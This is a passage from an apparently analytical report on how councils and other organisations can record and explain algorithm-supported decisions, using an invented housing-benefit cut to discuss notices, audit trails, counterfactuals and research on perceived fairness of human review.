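> Dear Mrs Daly,
>
> We have reduced your housing benefit from £104 to £38 a week.
>
> **Why we reduced it**
> You told us that your pension is £160 a month. Your August bank statement shows a payment of £600 from your pension scheme, and we treated this as your monthly pension.
>
> **How we decided**
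> This decision was algorithm-supported. A computer program selected your claim for a check, as it does with about 8 in every 100 claims. A housing-benefit caseworker then worked out your new award on 14 September. The check took 11 minutes, and no senior officer was involved.
>
> **What we read**
> We read your claim form and your August bank statement. We did not open the letter of 18 August from your pension scheme.
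>
> **If this is wrong**
> If the £600 was not a regular payment, please telephone us. You can ask a different officer to look at the decision again, and you can appeal. We enclose the details and the deadline.

The letter follows Privacy International's recommendations by giving the specific reason, the label, the caseworker's role, the length of the check and the ways to contest the decision. It gives the percentage of claims selected, a simpler version of the score distribution that Privacy International requests. The letter also shows Mrs Daly which payment the council misunderstood.

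A good reason to include the sentence about the unopened letter in the template is that no council would want to send it. A caseworker who saw it in a draft would almost certainly open the pension scheme's letter before continuing.

The notice leaves out the score of 83. Privacy International would include it, but the number would not help Mrs Daly recognise the £600, and the council might argue that the exemption for fraud-risk classifications lets it withhold the score. The notice also omits the model version and the provisional view, which an appeal officer can use but most claimants can't. Mrs Daly should still be able to ask for the full record.

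### Records that monitor the staff

A manager could use these records to compare how fast caseworkers work and how often their decisions are overturned on appeal. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23% said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. Some described colleagues who became depressed or less focused.

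Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some had seen colleagues become more careful. These are people's own impressions, and those who run a system may like its records more than the staff who appear in them do.

Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers and regularly check that the categories in a record still describe the work properly. Mrs Daly's council could allow access to an individual record only for an appeal, a complaint or a random audit, and give managers average times for whole teams. Managers would then take longer to notice a caseworker who never opens letters, but the planted test cases would reveal that problem without anyone tracking each click. The council should tell staff about the tests in advance.

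### Naming the reviewer

Diakopoulos wanted organisations to name the people behind their algorithms. Similarly, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, publishes advice that evidence of oversight should include the reviewer's name, their authority and the escalation route, and that an organisational chart is not enough. But this is evidence that an organisation can show a regulator, and it doesn't have to appear in a letter to the affected person.

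EU law makes a similar distinction. J.M., an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, asked the bank who had looked at his customer data in late 2013, when and why. The bank explained that it had been checking for a possible conflict of interest but refused to identify the staff. In June 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to know when and why an organisation's employees consulted their data. They have a right to the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their data-protection rights effectively, and the organisation must also take the employees' rights into account. Someone who doubts the organisation's explanation can complain to the regulator, which can demand further information.

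This supports putting the caseworker's job title in the notice and a staff code in the record, with the matching names in a separate file. People can usually challenge a decision knowing only the caseworker's role. Mrs Daly's appeal, for example, depended on the letter, not on who had failed to read it. She might have a better case for learning the name if she suspected the caseworker was a neighbour with a grudge, but the council could instead check for a conflict of interest and tell her the result.

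### Time stamps and reasons that prove too little

Staff can satisfy a time requirement without doing the work. Chappidi and colleagues describe "coffee badging", in which employees required to come to the office swipe their cards, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. If Mrs Daly's council set a minimum of 20 minutes per review, a caseworker could open every document and let the time pass without reading them.

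Time stamps are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. Nobody can read a 30-page file in 15 seconds, but a file that was open for 20 minutes may have gone unread. The council should therefore not set a target for review time, but it should look more closely at very short reviews. It still needs to test caseworkers to find out whether they notice what they read.

People may also change records afterwards. One of the survey's respondents had seen colleagues alter large amounts of information to meet performance targets, then change it back after an audit. Help Net Security describes a defence in which software signs each entry and links it to the one before, so that any later change breaks the chain. The article's author, who is developing such a tool, believes that any system built on these principles will satisfy the aim of Article 12. That claim is too strong, because a secure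 log also preserves entries that were misleading when they were written.

Reasons are harder to protect, because a caseworker can decide first and then look for a justification. The record makes this more difficult by including a provisional view and fixing the reasons before the caseworker submits the decision. Later explanations should be added with a date and never replace the original. An appeal officer can also compare the reasons with the documents opened. If the caseworker had written "pension scheme's letter confirms £600 a month", the officer would see from the record that the caseworker had not opened the letter. The record should also include whether a language model drafted the reasons, because fluent text would otherwise look like evidence of careful thought.

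None of this guarantees that the stated reason was the real one. The score of 83 may have made the £600 look suspicious to Mrs Daly's caseworker, even if the caseworker sincerely believed that the bank statement settled the matter. One record isn't enough to separate the two influences, but a pattern of caseworkers changing their provisional views after seeing a high score would be good evidence that the score matters.

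### The moral crumple zone

A detailed record of the caseworker's actions could also make the caseworker easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) studied accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who gets the blame for not noticing that a medical chatbot has recommended an unsafe combination of medicines.

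Blame can also shift to the affected person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases where generative AI had contributed to an accident or loss. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that provided it and the AI system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how this was calculated.

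That range is wide, and the users in these cases had given instructions to an AI system, not reviewed its output for a public body. Still, the experiment suggests that if officials at Mrs Daly's council can't blame the risk score, they may blame the caseworker who relied on it or say that Mrs Daly should have explained the payment.

The best protection is to record the conditions of the review as well as the reviewer's actions. Mrs Daly's caseworker took about 11 minutes, which is the average time available when someone has forty reviews to do in a 7.4-hour working day. The manager who set that workload shares responsibility for the unopened letter, and so does whoever designed the screen, if it displayed the mismatch prominently and the letter only as an attachment.

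These conditions only partly excuse the caseworker, who had the authority to leave the award alone and could have read the letter in a minute or two and telephoned Mrs Daly. In the drone experiment, people who had a real choice accepted more responsibility than those who had none. With the full record, the council could fairly ask the caseworker to do better and would also see that it needed to reduce the workload and correct the income field. If it only disciplined the caseworker, the next pensioner with a one-off payment could lose money in the same way.

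## How can the consequences and intended effects of a decision be explained to the people affected?

Mrs Daly's letter explains a cut the council has already made. People may also need to know how a decision could affect them, what the organisation hopes to achieve with the system, and what they could change or correct. An organisation can explain any one of these clearly without explaining the other two.

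### Envisaged consequences and the insurance app

The GDPR includes a duty to explain a decision's "envisaged consequences". The regulators' 2018 guidelines give the example of a car insurer that bases its premiums on how customers drive. The insurer offers an app that compares fictional drivers, including one who accelerates fast and brakes at the last minute. Graphics show customers how to improve such habits and lower their premiums.

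An app suits this case unusually well because the consequence is a price and customers can change how they brake. But they would still not learn whether the insurer wants fewer accidents or just more profitable customers, or whether anyone checks the result when a careful driver brakes hard to avoid a child.

The guidelines ask for real, tangible examples of possible effects. "A review may affect your entitlement" would not meet that standard, but Mrs Daly's council could easily give her amounts to compare with her rent. Housing benefit falls by 65p for every extra £1 of weekly income above a set level. Reading her pension as £600 a month instead of £160 adds £440 a month, or £101.54 a week, to her assessed income, which cuts her benefit by £66 a week. She was £528 short by the time she won her appeal, eight weeks after the cut.

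The right time to explain a decision depends on what the person can still do. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of how regulation connects explanations with the right to challenge public-sector AI, notes that policy texts don't specify when to explain, or whether to explain the whole system or one decision. A warning about consequences is most useful beforehand, while Mrs Daly can still send the pension scheme's letter with a note. Afterwards, she needs to know her exact loss and have a way to reverse it. For solely automated decisions, the ICO's draft guidance requires organisations to tell people the actual impact. Under the guidance, how an organisation should let people respond also depends partly on how far they can reverse or soften the impact within a certain time. For example, a pensioner whose rent is due in a fortnight needs a phone number to call more than a form to post.

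### The ICO and Turing explanation types

The most detailed British advice on the subject is the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute. It covers both AI that assists a human decision and AI that decides alone. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation. The last column of the table applies them to Mrs Daly's claim.

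| Type | What it explains | What the council could tell Mrs Daly |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the decision came out as it did | We treated a £600 payment as your monthly pension |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review the decision | The benefits team runs the score; a different officer can look again |
| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | Your claim form, your bank statement and a clerk's entry |
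| Fairness | How the organisation avoids bias, and whether it treated the person equitably | How often the score wrongly flags people of your age |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | How many selected claims turn out to be correct |
| Impact | What the system and its decisions may do to the person and to society | You will receive £66 a week less |

Each type includes a process-based explanation, which describes how the organisation designed and runs the system, and an outcome-based explanation, which describes what happened in a particular case. If a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, the ICO expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached their judgement with the AI's help. Mrs Daly's council would therefore have to explain the caseworker's reading of the bank statement as well as the score.

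The responsibility explanation covers the roles involved at each stage, any outside supplier, and who is ultimately accountable. After a decision, it should tell people whom to contact for a review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. The organisation can name a team instead of an individual. The ICO says the review should involve someone who implemented the decision. That person can explain what happened, but Mrs Daly's caseworker would also be defending the failure to open a letter, so a second officer should make the final decision.

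The ICO's main reason for giving impact explanations is to let people have some control over their part in a decision. People who understand the possible outcomes can better judge whether to go ahead, so the ICO thinks these explanations often work best before the decision is made. That reasoning fits an optional driving app, but Mrs Daly could not refuse a review without risking her benefit, so she would use the same information to prepare for one.

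Much of what the ICO lists under impact concerns the organisation's own planning, such as how it considered possible harms and will monitor them. A council could describe this at length without mentioning the £66. The ICO advises organisations to prioritise rationale and responsibility explanations in most cases. For benefits decisions, impact deserves equal priority, because people who do not realise how much they could lose may never read the reasons.

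Organisations do not have to adopt the six types. The ICO's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. The guidance has been under review since June 2025. The review has passed to the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

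The list of types came out of research in which the ICO (2019) found that no single approach to explanation suits every case. The ICO had also helped to commission citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a question before giving a view. When it published the first draft, it reported that most jurors thought an explanation of an AI decision should be similar to a human's in cases where a human would normally explain the decision. A housing officer explaining a cut in person would probably point to the £600 on the bank statement and ask what it was.

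### What people ask when they can choose the questions

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI and let them ask the questions. Half discussed a program that predicts job seekers' chances of finding work. A company had developed it for Austria's employment agency, but it never went live. The other half discussed a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls and also tracks sleep, movement and eating. Fifteen participants were people such systems might assess or monitor, or their relatives, and nine were professionals such as job counsellors and care workers.

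Each participant read a scenario in which a small citizens' referendum would decide whether to adopt the system. They questioned a researcher for 15 minutes, then for another 15 using a list of questions earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners, and then voted. They rated their understanding and confidence in their decision at the start and the end.

The participants asked 388 questions. Almost half, 187, were about the system's specifications, but participants asked many of these only after seeing the practitioners' list. Another 89 were about how people would use the system, 69 about its context and 43 about its data. Of the context questions, 18 were about why anyone wanted the system, nine about its consequences and four about who was responsible.

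Nine seems low for consequences, but participants were voting on a system for other people as well as themselves, and nobody stood to lose £66 a week. Some of the questions about use also concerned effects on people, such as whether a counsellor and a job seeker could still have a proper conversation. Schmude and colleagues turned the questions into a question bank for people new to AI. Mrs Daly's council could use it as a checklist if it added questions about money and deadlines.

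People who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. One counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the employment program. The researcher explained that it reflected the number of available jobs but also served as a proxy for where a person lived, which the counsellor called quite discriminatory. Someone given only a list of the program's inputs might have overlooked the phrase.

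An organisation may not want to disclose its real aim, and Schmude and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for adopting a system are often part of private deliberations. One remedy is to publish the stated aim alongside the measure managers use to judge success. DWP, for example, describes its aim as paying the right amount but scores councils on finding reductions. A claimant who saw both could decide how much weight to give the stated aim.

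After the conversations, nine participants were more confident in their decision, but only four felt that they understood the system better, and six felt that they understood it less. One job seeker said that talking had revealed how little they understood, so a lower rating may be a sign of progress. High ratings may not reflect real understanding either. One retired participant justified theirs by mentioning late-night television programmes about AI. The researchers did not test participants' factual knowledge.

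*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) asked people who use AI in their work, including doctors, what information they needed in order to act. The study does not focus on people affected by decisions, but they might ask the same questions. The participants wanted to know how to get help or give feedback, and what would happen after they did. They also wanted to know about consequences for people such as patients, but one doctor worried that reports from other users would spread anecdotes instead of evidence. A council that warns claimants about likely losses should therefore take the figures from its records.

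In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts answered questionnaires and were interviewed about explanations under the GDPR. They considered whether an explanation was complete and understandable, whether the provider had intended to clarify or confuse, and whether people could use the explanation to exercise their rights. "Your score reflected several risk factors" fails on the last point because Mrs Daly could not reply to it.

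### Workshops, scenarios and comics

Interviews reveal what people want to know, and co-design workshops also let participants help decide how the system or its explanations should work. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) held three online workshops at Kiva, a charity that channels small loans to borrowers around the world. Nine employees from five departments took part in groups of two to four, and each workshop had two one-hour sessions. The researchers chose people who knew about fairness problems facing borrowers, lenders or Kiva's local lending partners.

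Mixing departments lets a designer hear from someone who deals with the public. But no borrowers took part, and employees are likely to know which questions borrowers send in but not which ones they give up on asking. Mrs Daly's council should invite claimants as well as caseworkers. They could mark any sentences they would worry about or skip in a draft letter, rewrite them together, and see the next version before the council adopts it.

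Participants may also change their behaviour once they know how a system works. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) reports on a committee that divided a budget among projects, using a co-designed algorithm that combined individual and group votes. When asked whether the algorithm had influenced their decisions, one member said they had stopped considering projects with no chance, and another said they no longer used individual votes on favourite projects. Explaining consequences to claimants can also change their behaviour, sometimes in unwelcome ways. For example, a pensioner who learns that a review could stop their payments might withdraw a valid claim.

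A scenario is a short story about an invented person's case, like the referendum in the Austrian interviews. It lets people discuss benefits without revealing their own finances. The council could draw one as a four-frame comic: a pension scheme pays £600 in arrears, a clerk types 600 into the box for monthly income, a program selects the claim, and a caseworker looks at a bank statement beside a sealed envelope. Staff would then ask claimants what should happen next. If nobody mentions the envelope, the comic has not explained what a reviewer is for.

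People can also misread pictures. According to Schmude and colleagues, Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred visual explanations to text but had trouble interpreting them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore combined the two formats, and the council could do the same by captioning each frame.

### What-if tools

A what-if tool lets people change one fact and see how the result changes, but the evidence for such tools is mixed. Schmude and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on student admissions, in which interactive explanations improved lay people's comprehension. Bove and colleagues later tried interactive explanations for car insurance and found the opposite. They suspected that the results conflicted because the subjects differed.

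The regulators' driving app may still be a good idea despite the poor result with car insurance, because it shows a simple link between driving habits and price and may differ a good deal from what Bove and colleagues built. But an insurer should test its app on customers before relying on it to meet a legal duty.

Mrs Daly's council could offer a simple calculator. It would show an award of £38 if she entered a pension of £600 a month, and £104 if she entered £160, so she would see which figure the council had used. The calculator would need to include a question about whether each payment was regular, or she might enter the £600 herself and repeat the clerk's mistake. It would only calculate the award, so she could not use it to predict whether a caseworker would accept her evidence.

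Another common format shows how much each input counted for or against the result. Bertrand and colleagues tested such explanations for an automated financial adviser in a large survey. According to Schmude and colleagues, the explanations neither improved understanding nor helped users decide how much to trust the advice.

### Testing a draft notice

A comprehension test shows whether readers can use a notice. The council would first decide what a claimant must be able to do after reading it. In Mrs Daly's case, that means stating the new award, recognising the misread payment and knowing how to challenge the decision before the deadline. Staff would then give the draft and an invented claimant's papers to people who receive housing benefit, and set them those tasks. They would learn less by asking whether the letter is clear, because people would mostly say yes to be polite.

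Small rounds of testing are good at finding common problems. If a sentence confuses 30% of claimants, there is an 83% chance that it will confuse at least one reader in a group of five (1 − 0.7⁵). The council can then rewrite the sentence and test it on five new people.

Comparing two versions of a letter takes more people. Suppose 50 claimants read the old letter and 50 read the new one, and the share who can find the misread payment rises from 60% to 80%. The margin of error on that 20-point improvement is about 18 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. With 200 readers of each version, the margin would fall to about 9 points.

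Self-ratings can supplement these tasks. Schmude and colleagues suggest asking people how much they learned as well as how well they understand the system, because learning something new can make people feel that they know less. The council could also track what people do after it introduces a letter. At first, more calls about misread payments would be a good sign.

### A counterfactual explanation for Mrs Daly

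Programs that generate counterfactual explanations usually look for the smallest change to the facts of a claim that would have produced the desired result.

Suppose that the council's program calculates its risk score like this:

score = 15 + 2 × (months since the last check) + 0.1 × (monthly income entered − monthly income declared)

The council last checked Mrs Daly's claim 12 months ago. The clerk entered £600 and she declared £160, so her score is 15 + 24 + 44 = 83. The program selects claims that score above 70, so any change that removed at least 13 points would have kept her claim out of the queue.

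| Change | New score | What Mrs Daly could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk entered £470 | 70 | Very little, because she has never had an income of £470 |
| The clerk entered £160 | 39 | Recognise the mistake and ask the council to correct it |
| The council last checked her claim five months ago | 69 | Nothing, because she cannot change the past |
| She declared £290 | 70 | Nothing honest, because her pension is £160 |

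All four statements are true of the program. The first makes the smallest change to the clerk's entry, but the second is far more helpful. The last reads like advice to make a false declaration. Before sending a counterfactual, the council therefore has to rule out changes that are impossible, dishonest or meaningless to the person. Mrs Daly needed to know that a figure on her file was wrong, and nothing about her had to change.

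According to the ICO, counterfactuals can help people change something to get a better outcome next time, or challenge the decision. The explanation should be worded differently for each use. A loan applicant who earns too little may want to know what income to aim for, but Mrs Daly needed to know the figure so that she could dispute it.

A counterfactual can also go out of date. Suppose the council lowers the threshold from 70 to 60. A claimant whose other details match Mrs Daly's, but whose entered income is only £300 above the declared figure, scores 69. The program now selects this claim, which it would not have done last month. Outdated counterfactuals do more harm when people have worked towards a target, as when a borrower spends a year paying off debt and the lender then adopts a model with different criteria. The lender could put an expiry date on its advice and honour the old condition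 until then. It would have to accept some loans that its new model rates as too risky, so it would probably choose a short period.

The counterfactuals in the table also leave out the caseworker, who set the £38 award. Rerunning the program with different numbers doesn't show what the caseworker would have decided. The council could ask the caseworker to record, before submitting the decision, what evidence would change it. In Mrs Daly's case, the caseworker could have written "a letter showing that the £600 was a one-off payment". That would have been the best explanation she could receive, and writing it might have prompted the caseworker to look in the file.

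Such a statement is a person's prediction of their own judgement, and it may be wrong. Some caseworkers would stick to their decision even after seeing the letter they had asked for. The council could check these statements against what happened when claimants sent the evidence.

### Effects that no single outcome can show

Advice that is correct for one person may fail when many people follow it. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) points out that recommendations for reversing an unfavourable decision usually treat each person separately, even when places are limited. Suppose the council has 20 hardship grants for the highest-scoring applicants, and tells each of 100 unsuccessful applicants that three more points would have been enough. If all 100 gain three points before the next round, at least 80 will still get nothing. An honest notice would say how many grants there are and how many people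 applied.

The consequences of personalised content are harder to explain because there may be no single decision to point to. Veale and colleagues raised the case of people who consent to complex online personalisation that might lead to echo chambers, where they mostly encounter views they already hold, but could not say how an organisation should display such consequences. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, warns that heavy personalisation might also polarise social relationships by limiting people's exposure to other worldviews.

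A preview would not be enough, because small changes can add up. Suppose local news makes up 20% of the stories in a news app. Because a reader seldom opens these stories, the app cuts their share by 2% of its current level each week. The share is 19.6% after one week, a change nobody would notice, but about 7% after a year.

The company could show the reader that projection, or what the feeds of several invented readers would look like after a year. It should present these as illustrations, because the real outcome depends on what the reader clicks and on future changes to the app. It could also show each reader how their own feed has changed since they joined, with a button to undo the change. This record avoids most of the guesswork of a forecast, but it comes too late to inform the original consent.

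None of these displays would show polarisation, because it is a change in how groups relate to each other. Researchers would have to measure it across many users, and the company could then report the result alongside the individual projection. Similarly, Mrs Daly cannot tell from her benefit check letter whether the program selects pensioners with small workplace pensions more often than others, but the council could publish each group's selection rate and the share of its selected claims that turned out to be correct.

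### Uncertainty and the readers a draft may miss

Before a review, the council does not know whether or how a claim will change. The ICO recommends representing uncertainty clearly, for example with confidence intervals and error bars, which show the plausible range around an estimate. These may help an auditor, but a claimant would probably find counts easier to understand. The council could write: "Of every 100 claims we select, about 55 stay the same, 30 go down and 15 go up." If these invented figures came from 200 reviews, the true number going down per 100 could plausibly be from 24 to 36, so "about 30" is precise enough.

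Such counts describe a group, not Mrs Daly's chances. Her award was correct, so a proper review would have left it unchanged. The council should explain this, or people whose papers are in order may assume they have a 30% chance of losing money.

The ICO tells organisations to give particular thought to children and vulnerable groups, and to adapt the detail and language to what the reader already knows. Testing on a random sample of readers may not reveal which adaptations are needed. If 1 in 20 claimants uses a screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind people, a random group of five has only about a 23% chance of including one of them. The council should deliberately recruit people who use screen readers, people who read with difficulty and people who rely on a translation.

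The council needs to test its explanation differently for claimants with different reading needs. A blind claimant can check whether a screen reader reads the old and new awards in a sensible order, and whether a chart has a text version. A claimant who reads little English can explain the translated letter back to an interpreter, who may find that the translation says "complaint" instead of "appeal". Someone with poor literacy may do best with a telephone call, so the council should test the caller's script as well as the letter.

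*Updated guidance on automated decision-making, including profiling* (Singh, 2026) is the ICO's assessment of how its draft guidance affects equality. According to the form's instructions, the supporting documents cannot replace consultation with people who have lived experience of a protected characteristic, such as a disability. Staff are advised to consult relevant staff networks or other colleagues. A disabled colleague can spot many barriers but may be used to the regulator's vocabulary.

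Recruitment can be difficult. Schmude and colleagues contacted many organisations that care for older people, but none wanted to take part, so they approached retired people at an apartment complex instead. They recommend working with civil-society groups that already help people with money and legal problems. Some participants wanted to rely on someone else's judgement, and one asked whether the researcher would have voted for the system. Mrs Daly might likewise take her letter to a welfare adviser, so the council should also test its letters on advisers and put the details advisers need on a second page.

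### Acceptance without understanding

People can find an explanation reassuring without understanding it. One member of the *Komitee Equal Shares* committee admitted that they did not quite understand the method, but found it "good to know that somehow everything was taken into account." Two others felt relieved that the algorithm would take care of fairness. Their trust may have been justified, since the method was co-designed and the committee took part in the voting. A benefit claimant has neither advantage, and a well-designed letter could reassure them even if the award is wrong.

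The ICO lists reassurance as one purpose of an impact explanation, which is reasonable when the system works well. But an organisation that judges its letters by how reassured people feel will prefer a friendly paragraph about its safeguards to a plain sentence saying that a letter was never opened. Fewer appeals would then look like success, even if the number of wrong awards had not changed.

The council could check whether its decision letters help people notice mistakes by using the method it uses to test its caseworkers. It would give volunteers an invented claimant's papers and a decision letter, and half of the letters would contain a mistake, such as a one-off payment treated as monthly income. Staff would count how many volunteers objected to the wrong letters and how many to the correct ones. Suppose a warmer design raises the share of satisfied readers from 50% to 75%, while the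 share who find the mistake stays at 30%. Seven in ten people with a wrong award would still not know they had anything to appeal.

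## What changes when people are told that a human took part?

People usually rate an algorithmic decision as fairer when they learn that a person made it with the algorithm's advice. Learning that a person only supervised the algorithm raises their ratings less, if at all. Researchers know much less about whether this information helps people understand who decided, or leads more of them to challenge a wrong decision.

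Reading that a caseworker worked out her new award may affect Mrs Daly in three different ways. She may feel better treated, she may correctly understand that no program set the £38, and she may telephone the council. She will still be £66 a week short if the only change is that she feels better treated.

### Fairness ratings depend on what the human does

Job seekers value a human decision about as much as a large gain in accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers set each system's features at random so they could separate the effects of those features.

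| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can have a human look again after a rejection | 15.6 |
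| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Overall, job seekers chose systems with a human about 59% of the time and systems without one about 32% of the time.

Job seekers valued an appeal about the same whether an employer wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, although the higher rate leaves three times as many mistakes to correct. They therefore did not seem to value procedures only as a way of correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. They acknowledge that job seekers may instead have doubted that an appeal would work in such an error-prone system, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

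A human decision maker can also improve ratings of a public service. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system's assessment of a property triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants thought the civil servant with AI was more capable and more benevolent than AI alone, and rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The average rating for benevolence was still negative, rising from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3.

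*Algorithmic governance* (2025) found a similar effect in Finland, using survey experiments about child protection with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior administrators. Both groups saw automated decision-making as more legitimate when humans kept some discretion and when the algorithm was transparent. The effects were larger among the administrators, so an official who judges a draft notice by their own reaction may overestimate its effect on citizens.

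Two other recent experiments found no such effect. *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, a release from the University of Kansas, describes a study by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy in which nearly 250 people completed a mock job application and were accepted or rejected. They rated fairness about the same whether they learned that an algorithm, a manager or a manager using an algorithm had decided.

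In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people renew an identity card and apply for social housing at a self-service kiosk. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with AI advice. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but with about 14 people in each, the study could reliably detect only very large differences. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement, provided the oversight was meaningful and not symbolic.

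The human's exact role may explain some of the conflicting results. Yurrita and colleagues point out that several earlier studies gave the human a supervisory role, whereas their civil servant made the decision. Their own 2023 experiment on loans was one of these. In it, 267 people read about Kim, an invented applicant whom a bank had turned down for a loan. The researchers varied three main features of the story:

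- **Explanation.** Participants felt that the bank had informed Kim much better when it explained how each factor counted and what would have changed the result.
- **Human oversight.** It made no difference to the perceived fairness of the process whether a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- **A chance to contest.** Participants rated the process as fairer when Kim could object and add information, or ask a different person for a new decision. The two routes did about equally well.

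An employee who checks only uncertain cases may never have seen Kim's application, so participants had little reason to give the bank credit for the check. Mrs Daly would probably respond similarly if her council told her only that "staff monitor our systems".

An older experiment shows that people can miss human contact even when nobody has offered it. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a laboratory to discuss invented cases, including refused loans and frozen bank accounts. In every case, a computer had decided against the person. Participants called the process impersonal, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation".

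The researchers then compared four styles of explanation online. Among 325 people who each saw only one style, or no explanation, the type of case mattered more than the explanation. Style mattered mainly among another 65 people, who saw all four. Mrs Daly will receive one letter, so the first group is the better guide to her reaction. A council should not expect a new style of explanation to make its decisions seem much fairer.

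### Whether people understand who decided

High fairness ratings do not show that people understood the human's role. Binns and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made", which measures how well people think they understand. Wang and colleagues checked whether job seekers had noticed the changing error rates (92% had), but not whether they knew what the human in each system would do.

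Job seekers may give little weight to whether a human considers every applicant. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and an AI screens out 70 of them, whom no human ever considers, before a human chooses among the other 30. If the AI only makes suggestions, a human can consider all 100. Job seekers preferred the second arrangement by only three percentage points, and the gap did not grow when the AI made more mistakes. They may have missed the difference, or expected to be among the 30. In either case, an employer using the first arrangement could truthfully state that "a human makes the final decision" and still leave most rejected applicants wrongly believing that a human had considered them.

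People may also think of only one kind of human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out their homes. Most took human intervention to mean correcting the AI's errors when a decision is made, and only a few wanted to know about the people who shape a system earlier. A reader of Mrs Daly's letter might not suspect that a clerk's typing error had put her claim in the queue.

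The council could measure understanding by asking test readers whether the program set the new award (no), whether a person looked at the claim before the cut (yes), and whether that person read the letter from the pension scheme (no). Half of the readers would get the council's full letter, and the other half would get a version with only the sentence "A member of staff reviewed your claim". If most of the second group assumed that the caseworker had read everything, the short sentence would be misleading even though it is true.

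### Whether people challenge the decision

It is unclear whether people are more willing to challenge a human or an algorithm. Chao and Choi (2026) ran six experiments with more than 2,500 people, who imagined themselves in a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. When the decision went against them, they considered it fairer if it came from AI than from a human manager, and were less inclined to question or appeal it. They saw AI as less emotional and therefore more impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often copy human biases.

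Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, found a slight difference in the other direction, with respondents more likely to turn to legal processes when an algorithm had made the problematic decision. The setting may matter, because an employee can suspect a manager of favouritism, whereas Mrs Daly has never met her caseworker. Both findings come from comparing a human with a machine, so neither settles how she would react to a person who used an algorithm.

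Telling people that a human made a decision can also affect what they think they are entitled to. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reminds applicants of their right to human review of an automated decision. An applicant who reads that a manager has already decided may not think to ask for a review, even if the manager only clicked "reject".

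Counts of actual requests for review would be better evidence than stated intentions, but a low count would not mean that people were satisfied, since some may have had no way to ask. The ICO examined more than 30 employers and found that they did not consistently make sure candidates could challenge decisions, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

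The success rate of appeals can mislead too. Imagine that Mrs Daly's council sends 1,000 people a letter stating only that an officer reviewed their claim, and another 1,000 people a letter listing what the caseworker read. In each group, 100 awards are wrong. The first letter leads to 40 appeals, of which 30 succeed. The second leads to 100 appeals, of which 60 succeed. The second letter's appeals have a lower success rate (60% rather than 75%), but they correct twice as many wrong awards. The council therefore needs to know how many awards in each group were wrong, which it can estimate by auditing a random sample from each.

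The result also depends on who hears the appeal. An officer who trusts the first caseworker will reject good appeals even if the letter was clear. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research on procedural justice which found that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision maker hears it. However, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people refused loans cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out.

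### The risk of false reassurance

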